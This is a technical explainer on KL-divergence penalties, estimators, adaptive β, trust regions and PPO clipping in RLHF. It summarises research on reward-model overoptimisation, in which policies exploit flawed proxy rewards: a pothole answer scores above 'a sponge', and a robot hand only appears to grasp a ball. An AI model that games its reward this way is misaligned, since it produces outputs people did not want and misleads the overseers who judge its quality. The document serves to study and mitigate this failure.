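For each token in a response from the trained policy, the code divides the trained policy's probability by the reference model's and takes the logarithm. These log-ratios add up to the log-ratio for the whole response. If a token has probability 0.5 under the trained policy and 0.1 under the reference, it contributes ln 5, or about 1.61. A token that has a higher probability under the reference contributes a negative amount.

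This plain log-ratio is the estimator k1. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, described two alternatives in a blog post:

$$k_1 = \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

The model that learned to continue a passage cheerfully half the time, up from one time in ten, had a divergence of 0.51 nats. The estimators give these values for it:

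| Sampled continuation | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Gloomy | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

k1 and k3 are both right on average. k3 varies much less from one sample to the next here and is never negative, which makes it attractive for monitoring. k2 is wrong on average, although the error shrinks as the two policies get closer.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) also reduces the noise, by using the divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position instead of a value based only on the sampled token.

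### In the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence does not necessarily produce a good penalty, because the penalty changes the policy through its gradient, which depends on where the code puts the estimate.

One option is to subtract β times the KL estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The code then treats the penalty as a fixed number, and training makes responses with a large penalty less likely in the same way as responses with a low score. The other option is to add the estimate to the loss, which the training software differentiates directly. GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, made this option popular, using the k3 estimator.

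The gradient of the true divergence has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla \hat{k}] + \mathbb{E}\,[\hat{k}\,\nabla \ln \pi]$$

Here k̂ is an estimator whose average value equals the KL divergence. The first part covers how the estimate for a given response changes as the policy changes, and the second covers how often the policy gives each response. Putting the estimate in the loss supplies only the first part, and putting it in the reward supplies only the second.

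*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows how this affects each estimator placed in the loss. For k1, the first part averages to zero, so k1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy, while k1 in the reward supplies the whole gradient. For k3, the first part is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), known as forward KL. For k2, the gradient is right even though the average value is wrong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results.

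In the cheerful and gloomy example, let the policy have one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of a cheerful continuation. The gradient of the divergence with respect to that parameter is 0.55, and the common choices supply the following:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.55 | Reverse KL, as intended |
| k2 in the loss | 0.55 | Reverse KL, as intended |
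| k1 in the loss | 0 | Nothing |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | Forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | 0.15 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

The two gradients for k3 add up to 0.55, so putting k3 in both places gives the right answer.

With k3 in the reward, the gradient can have the wrong sign. If training has raised the cheerful probability to 0.9, the k3 penalty is 1.3 for a cheerful continuation and 5.8 for a gloomy one, because the ratio π_ref/π is large for responses that are common under the reference but now rare under the policy. The average gradient is −0.40, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference.

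Putting k3 in the loss always pulls towards the reference, but it leads to a different final policy. According to Tang and Munos, a forward KL penalty has the solution

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Applied to the three-response example at β = 2, this gives the exploit C a probability of 56% and a mean true reward of about −2.2. The reverse KL penalty at the same β held C to 1%. Forward KL weights each response by its reference probability, so it charges very little for making a rare response common.

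### What the wrong gradient did in training

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a problem with 100 possible actions. When they trained a policy only to approach the reference, using k1 in the loss let it drift further away, while using k3 brought it closer, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, the policy trained with k3 in the loss converged to the forward KL solution, as the theory predicts.

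With language models, the result depended on how far the policy was from its reference. On mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with k3 in the loss traced about the same curve of reward against divergence as one trained with the correct gradient. Tang and Munos suspect that the policy stayed so close to its reference that the two directions of KL hardly differed. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two policies started much further apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, whereas k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

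*A Comedy of Estimators* tested k1 and k3, each placed in either the reward or the loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models were trained on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, using four values of β between 0.05 and 1 for each placement. With k1 in the loss, which should behave like no penalty, Llama's training was unstable at three of the four values. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every value. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave the better final models.

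At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward averaged 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama showed the reverse pattern, gaining 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the science questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, describes the advantage as large outside the training domain, which fits Qwen but not Llama. The collection also claims that nearly every GRPO implementation has the k3 problem, and recommends moving the penalty into the reward until software libraries are corrected.

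Tang and Munos found similar curves, which seems to conflict with these gains, possibly because they compared policies at equal divergence, while *A Comedy of Estimators* compared them at equal β. Forward and reverse KL penalties with the same β can restrain a policy by different amounts, and in the second study a smaller β generally gave higher scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from the penalties differing in effective strength. The studies show that the wrong gradient can destabilise or weaken training, but neither used a learned reward model, so they do not measure its effect on reward hacking.

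k3 in the loss is not stable everywhere either. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. There k3 produced sudden spikes in the gradient, and only k2 trained stably and effectively. The study computed the penalty for whole responses, where the ratio inside k3 can become enormous. If the reference finds a response 10 nats more likely than the policy does, the ratio is about 22,000.

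A further problem is that each token in a response affects which tokens follow. An early word might be only slightly unusual for the reference but lead into a passage that the reference would almost never write. A penalty applied separately to each token in the loss ignores this effect, even with k2. Tang and Munos counted the log-ratios of all later tokens against each earlier choice, and in the imitation experiment this reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version. Placing k1 in the reward and summing it over the response has the same benefit.

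All these results assume that the policy in training also generated the data. Large training runs often generate responses with a slightly older copy of the policy, and then none of the placements in *A Comedy of Estimators* gives an unbiased gradient. In that paper's tests of a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, at three levels of delay, training was unstable without a penalty, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each stabilised it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that k2 also becomes biased on older data, though generally less than k1 or k3. That paper combines k3's value with k2's gradient, so that the logged KL estimate and the penalty's gradient are both correct when the current policy generated the data.

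### Adjusting β towards a target

Even with a correct gradient, a given β does not fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after every batch:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

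The error e is the relative distance from the target, limited to 20% in either direction. Suppose the target is 10 nats. At 11 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats, the raw error is 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the largest change possible in one update. If the divergence is below the target, β falls in the same way.

If β grows by 2% per update, it takes about 35 updates to double and 116 to grow tenfold. The sentiment runs lasted roughly 2,000 updates, so the controller had time to correct a poor starting value of β. It could do much less about a policy that ran away within a few dozen updates.

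Slow correction can also overshoot. In one small test in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive controller started at β = 0.05, and its reward began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having already moved a long way, which made the penalty grow until it outweighed the reward. A controller also doesn't guarantee that a run ends near its target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with starting values between 0.2 and 0.4, and still discarded every run that finished above 20 nats. The team found that such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

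Adaptive controllers have since become less common. Lambert reports that practitioners have returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes with verifiable rewards use no reference penalty at all. TRL, a widely used training library, dropped its adaptive controller in a rewrite.

### A fixed price or a fixed budget

With a fixed β, the policy keeps moving as long as further divergence raises the proxy reward by at least β points per nat, so the total divergence depends on the reward. A KL budget instead limits the total divergence, and the reward gained per extra nat at that limit can vary. If training finds the best policy in each case, every budget that restricts the policy corresponds to some β. In the three-response example, a budget of 0.044 nats and a β of 2 lead to the same policy.

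A KL penalty and a KL budget respond differently when the scale of the reward changes. If every proxy reward in the example doubles while β stays at 2, the result is the same as halving β to 1, and the mean true reward falls from 1.46 to 1.11. With a budget of 0.044 nats, doubling the rewards would leave the policy unchanged. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by scaling their reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text.

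A budget also limits the effect of a badly mistaken reward. Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 16 instead of 6. With β fixed at 2, C's probability rises from 1% to 59%. Under a budget of 0.044 nats, C's probability cannot exceed about 2%, whatever its score, because a higher probability would exceed the budget.

But a controller raises the divergence to its target as well as limiting it. When the divergence is below the target, the controller keeps lowering β, even if the policy can only gain more proxy reward through an exploit. With a target of 5.6 nats, the controller in this example would lower β towards 0.5, where 86% of responses are C. A hard cap doesn't require the policy to reach the limit, but training still pushes it towards the cap as long as that increases proxy reward. The best budget in this example is about 0.04 nats, but finding it requires the true rewards, which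 aren't available during training.

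## Does the penalty improve the result, or only stop training earlier?

A KL penalty could raise the true reward in two ways. It could steer training towards better policies, so that a penalised policy has a higher true reward than an unpenalised one that has moved equally far from the reference. Or it could just limit how far the policy moves, in which case stopping an unpenalised run earlier would work equally well. To find out which, researchers need to measure the true reward of many policies at known divergences.

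In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model built from human comparisons and a KL penalty against a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. In one experiment, they trained policies at a range of β values and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters.

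Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. Optimising for ROUGE, a standard automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, worked less well. When the team used ROUGE to pick the best of n summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

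The policies in this experiment differed in both β and divergence, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Measuring many more policies would have been expensive. Labellers had already spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons alone.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of the labellers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. They defined its score, the gold reward, as the true reward.

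The team used the gold model to label pairs of responses to the same prompt, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and they kept 10% for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised policies against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-n. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters. Because the gold model could easily score any response, the team could track the true reward throughout.

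They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. They also set β to zero in every reinforcement learning run except those that tested the penalty itself.

### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the model's parameters alone, but choosing the highest-scoring of n responses still changes how likely each response is to be the final answer. The resulting divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For one random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio between the new and old probabilities is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, which gives

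$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 1,000 samples, the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. For n = 60,000, it is 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 nats, the same as for a policy that gives only the top one in 22,000 responses. Drawing 60 times as many samples therefore adds only about 4 nats. These figures assume that ties are rare enough to ignore.

### Where the gold reward peaks

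Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. They found that two short formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both coefficients vary with the method and the reward model.

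Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. For reinforcement learning, a − b ln d − b = 0, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·exp(a/b − 1). Past the peak, the best-of-n curve falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gradually and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times its peak's KL divergence.

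The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low to higher divergences, but it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

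### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxy reward models were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, the team could use the same a for every reward model size, while b fell smoothly as size increased. The peak is very sensitive to b. If a is 1, for example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, whereas training on 8,000 different ones produced a much better reward model. The team could not find a simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

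Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the best achievable gold reward. Suppose the rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of its reference can then gain at most σ√(2K), which is 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons can at best identify the best of the responses they cover, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The best gain is therefore roughly proportional to

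$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \ln M\}}$$

Under this rule, ten times as much data justifies a KL budget only about 2.3 nats larger.

To test the data half of the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. A formula based on √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, even when label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. The results held when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the ideal KL-penalised policy, made by reweighting the 8,192 responses. They trained no policies, so the rule remains untested for reinforcement learning.

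### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both policies, and the gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy any more than the smaller one did.

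This differs from what happened in the simulated control tasks of Pan and colleagues, where larger networks sometimes learned exploits that smaller ones did not. Only two sizes were tested, so a sudden change at some larger size is still possible.

### Why KL can't compare different methods

At a given KL divergence, best-of-n had both gained and lost more than reinforcement learning. Doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats, all of which raise the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning instead updates the policy repeatedly, each time from the previous version. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

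Some of that movement may have nothing to do with reward. A policy that switches from "large" to "big" wherever it can moves away from its reference without getting better or worse. Conversely, a small, targeted change can have a large effect on behaviour. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimisation within one method but not between methods, so a safe limit of 10 nats for best-of-n is a poor guide to the safe limit for PPO.

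The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training policies with several values of β. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence, policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold reward. The penalty affected where training ended on the curve of gold reward against divergence, but did not measurably raise the curve. They describe its effect as equivalent to early stopping.

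In an idealised case, the equivalence is exact. Suppose that each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(0.1 × reward) and then rescales. After t updates, the policy is

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{0.1\,t\,r(y)}$$

This is also the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 10/t. In the earlier example with three responses and one exploit, an unpenalised run of this kind would reach the solution for β = 2 after five updates, for β = 1 after ten and for β = 0.5 after twenty. Stopping after five updates gives the same mean true reward, 1.46, as training to convergence with β = 2.

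Real training doesn't follow this path exactly. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so making one more likely also changes others, and the algorithm sees only a sample of responses. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the reference and still behave differently. This happened in the experiment, where penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones at the same divergence, but no higher gold reward.

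*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason to expect a penalty to do little more than stop training earlier. The penalty confines the policy to a smaller region, but training still maximises a faulty proxy within it.

A penalty that only stops training earlier can still be valuable. If the gold reward peaks at 20 nats and an unpenalised run would continue to 100, a penalty that holds the policy near 20 prevents the whole decline. It also removes the need to choose when to stop, but choosing β well still requires knowing roughly where the peak is.

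Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also restrains each update relative to a recent policy, which slows divergence from the starting policy even when β is zero, so the "unpenalised" runs were still restrained. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and the team could not explain why.

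### Evidence against the equivalence

Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, although training may take more steps to reach that distance. The curves Gao and colleagues measured contradict this, at least in their set-up.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence against the equivalence. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, early stopping with a KL penalty produced a higher win rate than early stopping alone, 52.8% against 44.2% for the largest model. If the penalty only stopped training early, a well-timed stop should have closed that gap. However, the experiments compared each method's selected policies rather than policies at the same divergence, so they don't show whether the penalty raised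 the whole curve.

Other methods can change how gold reward varies with divergence from the starting policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that models which responses the reward model can score reliably. Under the KL penalties, gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. The other method avoided over-optimisation at larger divergences too. A policy's true reward at 50 nats therefore depends on how it was trained, even if changing β alone made no difference in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

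### Training without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that never train a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two responses. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on human choices, using β times the log-ratio as each response's reward.

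In DPO, β controls how far the policy must move to fit a preference. A reward difference of 1 between two responses corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that people choose the one with the higher reward. Reaching that reward difference requires a difference of 2 between the two log-ratios when β is 0.5, and 10 when β is 0.1.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same log-ratios with different loss functions. They used seven values of β and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models again summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against those in the dataset.

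As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues, which includes a logarithm, fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so these data aren't evidence for the reinforcement learning formula over the best-of-n one.

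Win rates also rose and then fell during training. With weak penalties, most models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. Weakening the penalty and training for longer thus lowered win rates similarly, as the early-stopping account predicts.

Model size mattered more here than in the earlier comparison of two policy sizes. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its reference under the same settings and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. In these methods, the policy also serves as the reward model, so larger policies may over-optimise less because they are also larger reward models.

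The usual training statistics were little help in deciding when to stop. With DPO and SLiC, the implied reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's summaries. A lower training loss did not reliably mean better summaries either.

### Retraining the reward model

Another way to limit over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

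$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d\ln k$$

Retraining therefore adds b·d·ln k. A second round adds 0.69bd, a third 0.41bd and a fourth 0.29bd. The gain can't grow indefinitely, because the formula fails when each round covers only a very short distance.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. Over-optimisation weakened with each round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero when the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at that distance, however they combined the comparisons from different rounds. Most variants improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation always remained.

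The diminishing gains resemble the logarithm in the formula, but the best results came from a different procedure. It trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original version in every round. Restarting prevents distances from adding up across rounds, and a growing dataset should reduce b.

Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula assumes, but it worked badly. Policies that over-optimised early rarely recovered, even with a better reward model. In the variant that continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

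### The limits of a synthetic judge

A gold model can score thousands of policies with the same judge, which let Gao and colleagues compare β values at equal divergence. The experiments that used human labellers and GPT-4 as judges found the same rise and fall, so that pattern does not depend on using a reward model as the judge. Neither set of experiments repeated the comparison of penalised and unpenalised policies at equal divergence.

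Gold and proxy reward models may also make some of the same mistakes, especially when they have the same architecture and similar pretraining. A policy that exploits a shared mistake would raise both scores, which would look like real improvement in the experiment. The risk is probably greatest at high divergences, where responses least resemble the gold model's training text.

A synthetic judge also cannot show the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

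One of their own examples shows how a gold model can be wrong. They asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and picked the best of n answers with a small proxy reward model. The best of 10 was "A sponge", the correct answer, and its gold reward was 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, described as a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold reward was 0.55, so the experiment recorded the change as an improvement.

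## What stops a policy from changing too fast?

Advantage estimates are reliable only near the policy that produced the data, because they measure how well each action worked when that policy chose the other actions.

Suppose a response has two sentences and earns a reward of 1 if exactly one of them is a joke. The policy makes each sentence a joke independently with probability 0.2, so its average reward is 0.32. In the data, most jokes are paired with a serious sentence, so a joke earns 0.8 on average and a serious sentence earns 0.2. These estimates therefore favour more jokes in both positions. If the estimates held for a step of any size, raising the probability of a joke in each position to p would add 1.2 × (p − 0.2) to the average reward.

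| New probability p | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | −0.32 |

The prediction is nearly right for a small step and badly wrong for a large one. A large step can also make the next batch of data useless for training. At p = 1, every response contains two jokes and scores 0, so all the advantages are zero and the batch contains no better response to learn from.

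### From a bound to a limit

Trust Region Policy Optimization, or TRPO, rests on a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this bound to language models. Write μ for the policy that generated the data, π for the updated policy and T for the maximum number of tokens in a response. Then

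$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

J is the average reward, and ξ is the largest possible absolute reward. D_max is the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions at any point in a response. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others.

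If each sentence in the joke example counts as one token, the guaranteed gain is 1.2D − 4D², where D = p − 0.2. It peaks at 0.09 when D = 0.15, where the actual gain is 0.135. Above D = 0.3, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

TRPO turns the bound into a procedure that chooses the policy with the highest predicted gain among those within a fixed divergence of the old policy. The limit can use KL divergence instead of total variation because the square of the total variation is never more than half the KL divergence.

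For long responses, the bound is too strict to follow literally. With 1,000 tokens and rewards no larger than 1, keeping the deduction below 0.1 requires a D_max below about 0.0002. The total variation limits that Qi and colleagues use in practice are hundreds of times larger. They also prove a bound that deducts 4ξ times the average total variation, summed over the response. But the predicted gain cannot exceed 2ξ times that sum, so this second bound limits the possible loss but cannot guarantee an improvement. The theory gives a reason to restrict divergence at each step, but the size of the limit has to be set by experiment.

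### Clipping the ratio

TRPO's procedure needs information about how the gradient itself changes, which is expensive to compute for a large network. PPO uses a cheaper rule based on the ratio r between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the old one. For each token in the batch, it maximises

$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

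The clip function replaces any ratio outside a set range with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. If earlier gradient steps on the same batch have raised a token's ratio to 1.3, the function replaces it with 1.2.

- If the advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. Raising the ratio further leaves this value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the token stops pushing its own probability up.
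- If the advantage is −1, the two terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.3. This value improves as the ratio falls, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability down, back towards its old value.

At a ratio of 0.7 the reverse holds, so PPO blocks a further decrease but allows an increase. In both cases it removes the incentive to move further from the old policy but never blocks a move back toward it.

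PPO's clipping does not bound the KL divergence. It removes a token's gradient only after the token's probability ratio has left the allowed range, so a single large gradient step can take the ratio from 1 to 3. Clipping also does not pull the ratio back when the advantage favours the change. Updates for other tokens can push the ratio even further, because all tokens share the same network parameters. Clipping applies only to tokens in the batch, so the probabilities of all other tokens are free to change.

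The ratio is also a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. Total variation equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, but PPO checks this quantity on one drawn token at a time. Qi and colleagues compare two changes:

| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | PPO with ε = 0.2 | Probability moved | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Blocks | 0.0099 | 0.009 |
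| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The KL values weight outcomes by their probability under the old policy and treat all other tokens as one outcome. PPO blocks the first change but allows the second, even though the second moves about 19 times as much probability.

### Small steps add up

Even a strict limit on each update does not limit how far the policy can move over many updates. If the reference policy produces an exploit in one of every thousand responses, and each update can raise that probability by at most a factor of 1.2, the exploit can still make up more than half of all responses after 35 updates. The policy is then 3.4 nats from where it started, although no single update moved it by more than 0.02 nats.

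A step limit can prevent the jump from 0.2 to 1 in the joke example. It does not prevent a gradual move towards an exploit, because each update uses fresh data and its estimate of a higher proxy reward is correct. PPO slows the total divergence somewhat, as Gao and colleagues found, but does not cap it.

A reference penalty resists gradual drift from the reference policy but gives little protection against a sudden jump in a single update. When the penalty is part of the reward, the training code computes it before the update, so the penalty doesn't include the movement that the update causes. The jump first affects the penalty in the next batch, when the policy may already be producing useless data.

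### When the data come from a different policy

Clipping works as intended only if the old probabilities in the ratio are the ones used to generate the data, which is often not the case in large training systems.

One reason to limit how fast a policy changes is that its training data can be stale. An agent may take many steps to complete a task, and some attempts take far longer than others. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes severe idle time when the hardware waits for every attempt to finish. The model's developers therefore let generation and training run independently for agent tasks, so the policy may have changed several times before a response is used for training.

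The other reason is numerical. Developers generate responses with software built for speed and compute gradients with different software. Even with identical parameters, rounding and small implementation differences give the same token slightly different probabilities. Such details greatly affected GLM-5's training. Its attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier entries for each token, and some fast selection routines could return different results for the same input. With those routines, performance fell drastically after only a few training steps. A slower routine that always gives the same result solved the problem.

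The full ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy is a product of two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{current}}}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}$$

Here μ is the probability from the generation software, and π_old is the probability the training software computes with the same parameters. Many open-source implementations clip only the first part. Suppose a token had probability 0.50 during generation, the training software computes it as 0.40, and updates have lowered it to 0.34. The first part is 0.85, which is within PPO's range, but the full ratio is 0.68.

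Qi and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already sometimes solve. A stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% on them. Without a step limit, the gap between the two sets of probabilities grew until performance collapsed, even though the learning rate was very small. A method that clipped only the first part of the ratio collapsed too. Their own method, which measured divergence from μ, scored close to 100%, but it collapsed when they changed it to measure divergence from π_old.

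They then looked for the updates that caused the damage. Starting from the algorithm without a limit, they blocked only updates with a negative advantage on tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since generation. This stabilised training, although these updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. The team suggests that penalising a token the model considers likely can damage what it has learned. The test used low-precision arithmetic to expose instability, so collapse may be less common in ordinary training.

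Long tasks seem to make the problem worse. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five. He also describes a wider change in 2026, particularly for agents that use tools, from penalising divergence from a reference model to limiting divergence from the sampling policy.

### Measuring the probability moved

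Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). It keeps PPO's direction test, so it never blocks an update that brings a token's ratio back towards 1. If an update would push the ratio further from 1, DPPO blocks it only when the estimated divergence from the sampling policy exceeds a threshold δ.

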